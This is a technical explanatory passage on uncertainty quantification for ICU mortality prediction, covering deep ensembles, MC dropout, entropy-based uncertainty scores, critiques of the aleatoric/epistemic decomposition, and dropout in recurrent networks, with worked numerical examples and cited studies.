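For any patient, the ensemble's log loss is no worse than the average log loss of its members. Let q_m be the probability that member m gave to what actually happened, which is r_m if the patient died and 1 − r_m if not, and let q̄ be the average of these. The curve −log q is convex, so it never falls below its tangent at q̄:

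−log q_m ≥ −log q̄ − (q_m − q̄)/q̄

Averaging over the members removes the last term, because the differences from the average add up to zero:

(1/M) Σ −log q_m ≥ −log q̄

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Suppose three members predict risks of 10%, 30% and 50% for a patient who then dies. Their losses are 2.30, 1.20 and 0.69, which average 1.40. The ensemble predicts the mean risk of 30%, so its loss is 1.20. The third member did better than the ensemble, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

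The Brier score has the same property, and Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, point out that the gain is exactly the variance between members:

(1/M) Σ (r_m − y)² = (r̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (r_m − r̄)²

Neither result shows that the spread is the right size, because both hold for any set of predictions. Five copies of one network satisfy the inequality with a spread of zero. Adding random noise to the copies' risks would produce a spread, and the average would then beat the noisy copies, even though the noise contains no information about the patient.

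The earlier example of 200 patients shows what can go wrong. Model A used only age and model B only kidney function, and both had an ECE of zero. This is what happens when we average them:

| Group | True risk | Model A | Model B | Mean risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, failing kidneys | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Older, healthy kidneys | 10% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
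| Younger, failing kidneys | 10% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Younger, healthy kidneys | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.15, as the identity requires. But the ECE rises from zero to 0.20, because only 10% of the patients with a mean predicted risk of 30% die. Worse, the models predict identical risks for the older patients with failing kidneys, for whom the error is largest. A and B use different inputs, so they aren't a true deep ensemble, but members with the same inputs can make the same mistake just as easily.

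### Is an ensemble approximately Bayesian?

A deep ensemble replaces the posterior with M settings, all counted equally. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They noted that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting is correct and uses the data to find it, whereas an ensemble can combine its members into a model that no single member could express.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, disagreed. All the members of a deep ensemble have the same design, so as data accumulate they should settle on one explanation, much as a posterior does. They also argued that the goal is an accurate predictive distribution, which doesn't require exact samples from the posterior. Once an average includes one network from a low-loss region, a second from the same region adds little because it predicts nearly the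 same thing, while a network from a different region adds more.

They tested this on artificial data for which they could compute the Bayesian answer almost exactly, using 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to that answer, including in the gaps between clusters of data. Variational inference with independent Gaussian weights, which like MC dropout stays around one solution, was far too confident in the gaps. Drawing more samples from it barely helped, while adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the Bayesian answer.

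Critics reply that nothing makes the members appear in proportion to their posterior probability. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) notes that true posterior sampling needs carefully chosen noise during training, which ordinary ensembles lack. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño forecasts, each member sits at a peak of the posterior, so even an infinite ensemble would not match the whole distribution.

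In the model with a single weight, y = wx, the squared error has one lowest point, so every fully trained member has the same w. The members' predictions therefore have zero spread even with five training patients, when exact inference would give a wide spread. MC dropout has the opposite fault in this model, because its spread never shrinks as training patients are added.

Other researchers have looked for a definition of Bayesian inference that covers ensembles. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derived both deep ensembles and variational Bayesian methods from one optimisation problem over probability distributions, and used it to design ensembles whose members interact and provably converge. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) goes further and argues that ensembles average over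 a posterior exactly. Empirical Bayes learns the prior from the data. If the prior can take any form, the one that makes the training outcomes most probable puts all its probability on the best-fitting networks, and so does the resulting posterior. That argument seems valid, but the match is exact only because the learned prior excludes all weight settings that fit slightly less well, and a doctor would want epistemic uncertainty to include them.

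How closely an ensemble's mean risk and spread match those of exact inference matters more than its label. Wilson and Izmailov's experiment is encouraging on this point, although it used ten times the usual number of members on a very simple problem. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* also reports that ensembles with proven convergence have not beaten ordinary ones, so the lack of a convergence guarantee may matter little in practice.

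### Could one larger network do as well?

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between members is what makes ensembles useful. They trained 13 ensembles of five image classifiers each, then compared ordinary test images with images that were corrupted or came from other collections. The members disagreed more about the unfamiliar images, but each network on its own was also less certain about them. Among images with the same average single-network uncertainty, the members disagreed about as much on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, with differences that were only a few per cent or not statistically significant. They also showed that exact Bayesian inference does give more variance for unfamiliar cases in such a comparison, and concluded that nobody should treat the members as true draws from a posterior.

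Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. The two approaches also tended to help with the same images. Their improvements over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary set and 0.76 on the new one. Abe and colleagues suggest that disagreement between members largely reflects how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

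Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for simpler models in which only the last layer is trained. When each member has more features than there are training examples and is trained without a weight penalty, the average of infinitely many members equals one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is then the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the wide model's. This variance matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty only if the features are Gaussian, and those of real networks generally aren't.

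It is unclear how well the theory describes risk models. The networks in Meijerink and colleagues' ensemble each have about 82,000 weights and learn from 14,681 stays, so they have plenty of spare capacity. But they switch off half their units during training, which is much heavier regularisation than the theorem assumes. Death in intensive care is also much less predictable than the label of a photograph, so a predicted risk near 50% is often correct and need not mean that the patient is unfamiliar.

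The main argument for keeping the ensemble is that a larger network still gives only one predicted risk per patient, with no sign of how much retraining would change it. Abe and colleagues found the same range of disagreement for familiar and unfamiliar images, but some images within each group caused more disagreement than others, so their results don't rule out using disagreement to estimate that change. Even on Dern and colleagues' interpretation, a wide spread is a sign that a bigger network might well give a different answer, though data from more such patients wouldn't necessarily settle the question.

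Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a simple and reliable way to improve predictions, because training one large network to match an ensemble can be difficult. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still treat them as the gold standard in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, but note that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once developers calibrate the individual networks.

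### Variants

**Bootstrapped members** are each trained on a different random sample of the patients, drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset, so each sample includes only about 63% of the patients. On the mortality benchmark, a member would train on about 1,200 of the roughly 1,900 deaths in the training set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their networks worse and that random starting weights already gave enough variety. An ensemble of logistic regressions does need bootstrapping, because its members would otherwise be identical. Meijerink and colleagues used five bootstrapped logistic regressions as a simple comparison for their deep ensemble.

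**Anchored members** are each pulled towards their own random point, drawn from the prior, instead of towards zero. This solves the problem with the one-weight model. If member m has anchor a_m and the penalty has strength c, training gives

w_m = (N S_xy + c a_m)/(N S_xx + c)

With few patients, the anchors dominate and the members' predictions differ. As the number of patients N grows, the anchors matter less and the spread shrinks towards zero. In this model it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, faster than the 1/√N of exact inference.

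In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) compared these variants on the 48-hour mortality task, using 588 summary features per stay. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs.

| Method | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.847 | 0.842 |
| MC dropout | 0.849 | 0.844 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.837 | 0.832 |

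Ensembling barely changed the AUROC, for which Jensen's inequality gives no guarantee. Bootstrapping did no harm here. The anchored ensemble, which has a stronger Bayesian justification, did slightly worse. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the anchors kept members from reaching the same good solution.

**Members of different sizes or designs** let an ensemble reflect uncertainty about the design, which an ordinary ensemble leaves out. Abe and colleagues built such ensembles from image classifiers of similar accuracy. If accuracy differs, the spread may simply reflect one poor member. The mixed ensembles performed no better on unfamiliar images than single networks that matched them on familiar ones.

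**Shared bodies with several heads** save computation. One large network, the body, summarizes the record, and several small output layers, the heads, each turn that summary into a risk. The heads can only disagree about how to use the summary, and none can recover important information that the body missed. If developers freeze the body and train single-layer heads on it with the usual loss and a weight penalty, the heads all end up identical, for the same reason that logistic regressions do. Splitting the network earlier allows more disagreement but saves less computation. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related method, BatchEnsemble, in which members share most of their weights and differ only by small multipliers. Zamyatin and colleagues recently found that its members behave almost like a single network.

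### How many members, and at what cost

| | MC dropout with T passes | Deep ensemble with M members |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One run | M runs, which can go in parallel |
| Prediction | T passes | M passes |
| Storage | One set of weights | M sets of weights |
| Meijerink and colleagues' settings | 1 run, 100 passes, 1 set | 5 runs, 5 passes, 5 sets |

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) treats MC dropout and deep ensembles as needing similar amounts of computation for prediction. This is true when the number of dropout passes (T) equals the number of networks in the ensemble (M), but in practice T is often much larger than M. Meijerink and colleagues' ensemble took five times as much training as their MC dropout network, but only a twentieth of the computation for each new patient.

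Five members are usually enough to improve the predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cut the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five. Using ten networks lowered it only slightly further, to 18.7%. The negative log-likelihood fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then to 0.79.

Measuring the spread takes more. Suppose that the risks from endless retraining would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for some patient. An ensemble of M members would then give these results, using M − 1 in the formula for the standard deviation to correct for small samples:

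| Members (M) | Typical error in mean risk | Estimated standard deviation, 9 times out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 points | 4 to 15 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 6 to 14 points |
| 30 | 1.8 points | 8 to 12 points |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 9 to 11 points |

With five members, the estimated spreads for two patients could easily differ by a factor of two even when their predictions are equally unstable. Five members are therefore reasonable for improving the mean risk estimate, but too few for ranking patients reliably by how much the members disagree. Using 30 or more would be safer for ranking.

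Whether a hospital can run 30 members depends on the size of the network. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) warns that ensembles can be hard to deploy in clinical systems with strict limits on memory or response time. This is an obstacle for large transformers, but 30 copies of Meijerink and colleagues' network would take up only about 10 megabytes, so for models of that size these limits are a weak reason to stop at five members.

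## Turning many predictions into an uncertainty score

To rank patients by uncertainty, we have to reduce each patient's list of predicted risks, r₁, …, r_M, to a single number, where M is the number of passes or members. Ulmer and colleagues used the standard deviation, predictive entropy and mutual information on the 48-hour mortality task. The choice matters a good deal because predictive entropy doesn't reflect how much the predictions in the list disagree.

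### The scores

**The standard deviation** of the predicted risks is in percentage points, like the risks, so it is the easiest score to explain to a clinician.

**Predictive entropy** measures total uncertainty about whether the patient will die. It is the entropy of the mean risk, H(r̄), where H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r). It is zero when the mean risk is 0% or 100% and peaks at 50%, where it equals log 2, or 0.693 nats with natural logarithms. Concrete Dropout uses the same function H in its penalty on the dropout rate.

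**Expected entropy** is the average entropy of the individual predictions, (1/M) Σ H(r_m). If member m's predicted risk were correct, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome would be H(r_m). Nobody knows which member is right, so the score averages over all of them. Researchers commonly use it to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

**Mutual information**, which researchers use to measure epistemic uncertainty, is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. It is how much we should expect to learn from the patient's outcome about which member is right. It is never negative, by Jensen's inequality, and it is zero when all the members agree, because the outcome then favours none of them.

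Total uncertainty therefore splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

H(r̄) = (1/M) Σ H(r_m) + mutual information

The earlier split of the outcome's variance has the same form:

r̄(1 − r̄) = (1/M) Σ r_m(1 − r_m) + (1/M) Σ (r_m − r̄)²

The last term is the squared standard deviation of the predicted risks. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives both splits from one principle, in which the choice of proper scoring rule determines the measure of uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the expected loss if the mean risk is correct. For a mean risk of 30%, the expected log loss is 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.611, which is the predictive entropy. The expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is the variance of the outcome.

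The entropy version is more popular. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as standard for selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and active learning (choosing the cases that would be most useful to label next). *probly* (2026) still calls it standard practice, despite years of criticism.

### Two patients with the same mean risk

Suppose that a five-member ensemble gives these predictions for patients A and B:

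| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | 0.30, 0.29, 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 |
| Mean risk | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.006 | 0.22 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Expected entropy | 0.611 | 0.484 |
| Mutual information | 0.0001 | 0.127 |
| Total variance | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average variance of the single predictions | 0.21 | 0.16 |
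| Variance between predictions | 0.00004 | 0.05 |

The entropies of patient B's five predictions are 0.199, 0.325, 0.562, 0.688 and 0.647, which average 0.484. Subtracting this from the total entropy of 0.611 leaves 0.127 as the epistemic part. This is about a fifth of patient B's total uncertainty, compared with about a quarter when measured by variance. Almost none of patient A's uncertainty counts as epistemic.

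B is an extreme but possible case. Dusenberry and colleagues trained 200 recurrent networks with different seeds, and the networks' predictions for a single patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. B's members would also lead to different treatment decisions at any threshold between 5% and 65%.

### Predictive entropy and closeness to 50%

With a yes-or-no outcome, predictive entropy depends only on the mean risk. It therefore ranks patients by how close their mean risk is to 50%, whether or not the members agree. On a task where 13% of patients die, few have a mean risk above 50%, so a hospital that referred the patients with the highest entropy to a clinician would mostly be referring those with the highest predicted risk.

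A single network can provide the same kind of score. Ulmer and colleagues scored their single networks both by entropy and by the probability of the likelier outcome, a common baseline. For two outcomes these always give the same ranking, so they amount to one test. (The appendix to their paper describes entropy the wrong way round, as low when the probabilities are evenly split, but gives the right formula.)

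Predictive entropy can still be useful. If the risks are well calibrated, a prediction near 50% is the most likely to be wrong, so a score meant to find errors should rank it first. But the ensemble then helps only by improving the mean predicted risk. To show that disagreement between its members adds information, a test has to remove the link between the score and the predicted risk.

### Disagreement near 0% and 100%

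The standard deviation and mutual information do respond to disagreement, but they also depend on where the disagreement occurs. The reason is the slope of the sigmoid that turns each logit, a, into a risk. This slope is r(1 − r), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and only 0.02 at 2%. For small spreads,

SD(r) ≈ r̄(1 − r̄) × SD(a)

mutual information ≈ Var(r) / [2r̄(1 − r̄)] ≈ ½ r̄(1 − r̄) × Var(a)

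The same disagreement between logits therefore produces much less mutual information when the predicted risk is near 0% or 100%. The table gives exact values for three patients, each scored by two ensemble members.

| Logits | Predicted risks | SD of logits | SD of risks | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 27% and 73% | 1 | 23 points | 0.111 |
| −5 and −3 | 0.7% and 4.7% | 1 | 2.0 points | 0.009 |
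| −7 and −3 | 0.1% and 4.7% | 2 | 2.3 points | 0.015 |

The third patient has twice the logit spread of the first but less than a seventh of the mutual information. As the predicted risk gets closer to 0% or 100%, uncertainty can even rise on one scale while it falls on the other. In the three-unit dropout example, doubling every contribution lowers the predicted risk from 18% to 5%, which reduces the entropy, but it also doubles the standard deviation of the logit.

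Which scale is better depends on the purpose. A clinician who would start a risky treatment only above a 20% risk can ignore the difference between 0.1% and 4.7%. When the decision is whether to send someone home, a roughly fifty-fold disagreement about the risk of death might matter a lot. Logit spread may also reveal an unfamiliar patient whose predicted probabilities the sigmoid has pushed close to zero, although it can be large just because the network is confident.

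In practice, the mean risk limits the standard deviation but doesn't determine it. Dusenberry and colleagues plotted the two for every patient in their validation set and found no simple relationship. On average, predictions varied less for patients who survived, as the flattening of the sigmoid would suggest.

### Are the two parts really separate?

Expected entropy is only the model's current estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the part that more training data could not remove. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that this estimate can be too high or too low whenever epistemic uncertainty remains. Patient B's expected entropy is 0.484, but the aleatoric uncertainty would be only 0.199 if B's true risk turned out to be 5%, and 0.611 if it turned out to be 30%, in which case all of the ensemble's total uncertainty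 would be aleatoric.

They also argue that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance. Suppose a model has no information about a patient, so every risk from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The expected entropy is then 0.50 nats and the mutual information only 0.19, so most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 only if half the predictions are 0% and the other half 100%, even though those predictions narrow the risk to two values and so reflect less ignorance than an even spread.

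For this reason, Wimmer and colleagues doubt whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty then gives zero, however unpredictable the outcome is, so the difference is at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

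Another of their objections seems weaker for clinical risks. They want a measure of epistemic uncertainty to stay the same if every prediction shifts by the same amount. Adding 20 percentage points to each of B's risks lowers the mutual information from 0.127 to 0.107, while the standard deviation stays at 0.22. But predictions of 1% and 5% arguably disagree more than predictions of 48% and 52%, because 5% is five times 1%. Mutual information is about nine times as high for the first pair.

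*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) is among the papers that propose variance as a replacement for mutual information. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts variance on the grounds that it avoids mutual information's problems. Variance passes the shift test, but it doesn't solve the problem of ignorance. For the model with no information, the variance between predictions is 0.083 out of a total of 0.25, so two thirds of the uncertainty still counts as aleatoric.

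Experiments support the critics. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers, including ensembles of ten networks, on growing shares of the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty shouldn't depend on the number of training examples, yet the estimates of it fell in three of four cases as they added more examples. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) split the entropy for twelve methods, including MC dropout and deep ensembles, on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for every method. Ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, which would naturally produce some correlation, but they estimated that it would be no higher than 0.45.

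Mutual information and expected entropy probably tend to rise and fall together in mortality prediction too, unless the logit spread differs greatly between patients. By the approximation above, both rise as the mean risk approaches 50%.

### What a small ensemble can't show

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) identified a further problem with having few members. With M members, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible whenever the expected entropy is below log(2)/M, which is 0.139 nats for five members.

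Suppose four members predict a risk of 0% and the fifth predicts 35%. The mean risk is 7%, and by their proof for two outcomes, no other five predictions with that mean have higher mutual information. Even so, the epistemic part (0.124) is smaller than the aleatoric part (0.129). For a five-member ensemble, the aleatoric part must be larger for every patient with a mean risk below about 7%, which may well be most patients on the mortality task. With 100 members, this threshold drops to about 0.03%.

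A small ensemble also underestimates mutual information on average. The standard deviation has the same bias, and dividing by M − 1 instead of M would raise B's from 0.22 to 0.25. Comparing the raw scores of a five-member ensemble with those of 100 dropout passes therefore slightly understates the ensemble's relative uncertainty.

In Christensen and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the epistemic share of total uncertainty rose as ensembles gained members and fell as networks got larger, to about 20% for the largest. The aleatoric score was often better than the epistemic score at detecting images of unfamiliar classes, even though epistemic uncertainty is supposed to reflect what a model hasn't learned.

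### Replies to the critics

Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction and blame the failures on particular mathematical frameworks. Some evidence supports this view. Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between two scores when they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate measure of distance from the training images. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also estimates the two separately, using the variance of an ensemble for epistemic uncertainty and a learned measure of ambiguity for aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble variance tracked the model's errors, and the ambiguity measure tracked disagreement between human annotators where annotations were available.

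Separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty seem possible, but splitting one set of predictions is a poor way to get them. Aleatoric estimates are also harder to check for patients than for images, because several people can label the same image but each patient has only one outcome.

Others think two categories are too few. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions contradict each other. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) treat mutual information as an estimate of how much predictive entropy would fall with unlimited new data, and show that this estimate can be far off. They suggest mutual information is closer to a measure of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. This would explain why it can help in choosing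 new training data even though it doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

Mutual information can also leave out much of the epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation* (2025) argues that many methods capture the randomness of the training procedure but not the uncertainty from training on one particular sample of data. Standard deep ensembles have this limitation because all members learn from the same patients. So although a high score is good evidence that retraining would change the prediction, a low score is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

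### Why the spread is not a confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies, each with a new sample of patients. Neither MC dropout nor a standard deep ensemble repeats the sampling of patients, so reporting patient B's risk as "30%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 65%" could mislead readers.

The range of five predictions could serve as such an interval under strong assumptions. If each member were equally likely to land above or below the true risk, independently of the others, all five would land on the same side only 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6% of the time, and their range would contain the true risk the other 94%. But members that share their data and design also share errors. In the earlier example, both models gave the older patients with failing kidneys the same wrong risk, so an interval between the two predictions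 would have had zero width.

We can't directly check how often the intervals contain a patient's true risk, because we only see whether the patient died. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, instead used nine datasets where the target is a measured number, such as the strength of concrete. They took the middle 95% of the predictions from 40 networks or 200 dropout passes and counted how often this interval contained the observed value. The results below are averages over the nine datasets, with widths in standard deviations of the target.

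| Method | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 94% | 2.2 |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 1.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 63% | 0.5 |
| MC dropout | 60% | 0.8 |
| MC dropout, last layer only | 18% | 0.2 |

Coverage also varied widely between datasets, from 39% to 92% for the ensemble and from 36% to 92% for MC dropout. These figures are partly a result of the test's design, because the intervals included only the spread of predictions and not the noise in the observed values. They might have covered the true averages more often. Still, they would have badly misled anyone who read them as ranges for actual outcomes. The gap between the two versions of MC dropout also shows that interval width depends strongly on where the developer applies dropout.

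For classification, Kompa and colleagues used the smallest set of labels whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. On handwritten digits, the ensemble's sets contained the right label 99.8% of the time. Once the digits were rotated, the sets grew from an average of 1.0 labels to 2.1, but contained the right label only 52% of the time on average. Such sets are little help with a yes-or-no outcome, because patients A and B would both get the set "dies or survives", which is always correct.

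Developers can widen intervals until they reach 95% coverage on past cases, but that figure is an average over all patients. Kompa and colleagues note that no method can, in general, guarantee coverage for every kind of case. Intervals that are right for 95% of patients overall could still fail for most patients with a rare disease. A plain description such as "five retrained networks gave risks between 5% and 65%" would be accurate for patient B and doesn't imply any guarantee.

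## Uncertainty in recurrent models of patient histories

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every hour of a patient's record, so a prediction at the end of a 48-hour stay uses them 48 times. This makes no difference to a deep ensemble, because each member processes the whole record with its own weights. With MC dropout, the developer has to choose between using one dropout mask for the whole record and drawing a new mask every hour.

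### Why new noise every hour damages the memory

Suppose that a high lactate reading in hour 1 sets one entry of the hidden state to 1, and that the network has learned to carry this entry forward unchanged. If dropout applies to the hidden state with p = 0.2 and a new mask each hour, the chance that the entry is kept in all 47 draws up to hour 48 is 0.8⁴⁷, or about 1 in 36,000. Dividing the kept values by 0.8 each time holds the average at 1, but it makes the entry 36,000 times too large in the rare case that it is kept throughout. Training can't fix this, because no weight can restore an entry that has become zero.

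In an LSTM, the damage from dropout depends on where the mask is applied. Masking the memory cell erases stored values. If the mask is applied only to the copy of the hidden state that feeds the gates, the stored values survive, but the gates open and close erratically, and each hour's error carries over into the next.

Early users of dropout did not apply it to recurrent connections. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, cite an earlier explanation that recurrence amplifies dropout's noise, and show that dropout works well on the other connections. Restricting dropout this way preserves the network's memory but does nothing to stop the recurrent weights from overfitting. It also limits MC dropout. Every pass uses the same recurrent weights, so the spread of predictions leaves out uncertainty about how the network should update its summary of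 the patient's stay.

### One mask per record

In *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) based their solution on the Bayesian argument for MC dropout. In that argument, each mask represents one complete setting of the network's weights, so changing the mask every hour would mean switching networks 47 times over 48 hourly steps. Each pass should therefore use the same mask from the first hour to the last.

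For an LSTM, the update at hour t becomes

(i_t, f_t, o_t) = sigmoid(W [x_t ∘ m_x, h_{t−1} ∘ m_h])

g_t = tanh(W_g [x_t ∘ m_x, h_{t−1} ∘ m_h])

c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ g_t

h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

- x_t holds the measurements for hour t, and h_{t−1} is the hidden state from the hour before.
- m_x and m_h are the masks. They have no subscript t because the network draws them once per pass.
- c_t is the memory cell, and g_t is the candidate for what to add to it.
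- The gates i_t, f_t and o_t control how much of the candidate enters the cell, how much of the old cell stays, and how much of the cell the hidden state reveals.
- W and W_g are the weights, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry.

To follow one pass through three hours, take an LSTM with a single memory cell and two inputs, lactate (L) and heart rate (H), both scaled so that 0 is typical. For simplicity, fix the gates at i = 0.5, f = 0.9 and o = 1, and let the candidate be

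g_t = tanh(0.5 L_t m_L + 0.5 H_t m_H + h_{t−1} m_h)

where the weights already include the division by 1 − p. The patient's lactate falls from 2 to 1 to 0, while the heart rate stays at 1. In this pass, the mask drops heart rate.

1. In hour 1 the memory is empty, so g = tanh(1.0) = 0.76. The cell becomes 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38, and the hidden state is tanh(0.38) = 0.36.
2. In hour 2, g = tanh(0.5 + 0.36) = 0.70. The cell becomes 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.69, and the hidden state is 0.60.
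3. In hour 3 lactate contributes nothing, so g = tanh(0.60) = 0.54. The cell becomes 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.89, and the hidden state is 0.71.

If the last layer computes the logit as 5h − 5, the predicted risk is 19%. Other masks give other risks:

| Mask drops | Cell, hour 1 | Cell, hour 2 | Cell, hour 3 | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 30% |
| Heart rate | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 19% |
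| Hidden state | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 21% |

Each pass uses the same mask for all three hours, so the 19% prediction comes from a network that never uses heart rate. If the mask changed every hour, the network might use heart rate in hours 1 and 3 but not in hour 2. In the last row, the mask removes the old hidden state from the candidate's input, but the cell still keeps 90% of its value each hour, so the early lactate reading isn't lost.

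In Gal and Ghahramani's method, a mask that drops a word drops every occurrence of it in the text. In a patient record, the same rule would remove a drug code wherever it appears in the stay.

Gal and Ghahramani tested their method, which uses one dropout mask per sequence, only on language tasks. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A large LSTM scored 127.4 without dropout and 78.4 with Zaremba and colleagues' version of dropout. With one mask per sequence, it scored 75.2 when dropout was off at prediction time and 73.4 when its predictions were averaged over 1,000 passes with dropout on. This is good evidence that the method improves predictions, but they left the study of its uncertainty estimates to later work.

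Their results also depend on an arbitrary choice about how to store an LSTM's weights. A programmer can use one large matrix, so that all the gates share a mask, or separate matrices, so that each gate can have its own. The two versions compute exactly the same function without dropout, but with dropout they define different sets of networks, and the perplexities were 74.1 and 73.4. A patient's uncertainty score could therefore depend partly on how the programmer stored the weights.

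*Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) also starts from the loss of information in LSTM memory cells, but offers an alternative to using one mask per sequence. It reports that its form of recurrent dropout beat Gal's in almost all comparisons. Those comparisons were about preventing overfitting, so they don't settle which method gives the more useful spread of predictions.

### Early medical uses

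Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2017), in *Bayesian LSTMs in medicine*, ran LSTMs with 100 dropout passes on four sets of medical signals, such as heart sounds and electrocardiograms, rather than on full patient records. In most experiments they drew new dropout masks at every time step, but only for the input and output connections. Averaging the passes slightly raised accuracy on the three sets where they measured it, for example from 98.2% to 98.3% for heartbeat types and from 94.5% to 95.2% for outcomes after brain injury.

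Some of these accuracies are hard to interpret. One dataset had 134,812 short segments from only three newborns, and the researchers split the segments at random into training and test sets. An LSTM could have reached its 99.8% accuracy partly by learning to recognise each baby.

The evidence on uncertainty is even more limited. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby show examples of confident and uncertain classifications, which they describe as cherry-picked. For heart sounds, they labelled a recording as noisy if the standard deviation of its predictions exceeded 0.13. The score rose from 0.778 with the ordinary LSTM to 0.798, but the ordinary LSTM used a different rule for noisy recordings, so the gain could come from averaging the predictions, the rule or both.

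Researchers found that LSTMs trained badly with dropout rates around 0.5. They recommended rates below 0.2 but acknowledged that lower rates weaken the uncertainty estimates.

Qiu and colleagues used a convolutional network in their 2019 mortality study. In *Modeling uncertainty in deep learning models of Electronic Health Records*, Qiu (2020) used GRUs instead and compared Monte Carlo dropout with deep ensembles on the 48-hour mortality task. The AUROC was 0.859 for an ordinary GRU, 0.862 with 100 dropout passes and 0.866 with an ensemble of 100 networks. The confidence intervals were around ±0.02, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

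Qiu's model applied dropout only after the recurrent layer, so all 100 passes shared one summary of the stay and differed only in how they turned it into a risk. The uncertainty score is a bigger problem. Qiu's formula for the dropout version adds up −r log r over the passes, where r is the predicted risk. By this formula, 100 passes that all give 30% score higher than 50 passes at 10% and 50 at 50%. For a given average risk, the score is highest when the passes agree, so it can't serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

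### Two hundred networks with the same AUROC

Dusenberry and colleagues studied how recurrent networks trained on the same patient records disagree. They grouped each MIMIC-III patient's drugs, laboratory results, notes and other events into one-day blocks and fed these to an LSTM with 1,024 units. The network combined the final hidden state with background facts such as age and sex to predict death in hospital. After an automated search for good settings, they trained the same design 200 times, changing only the random seed.

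| Measure on the test set | Average of 200 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.862 | 0.003 |
| AUPRC | 0.389 | 0.006 |
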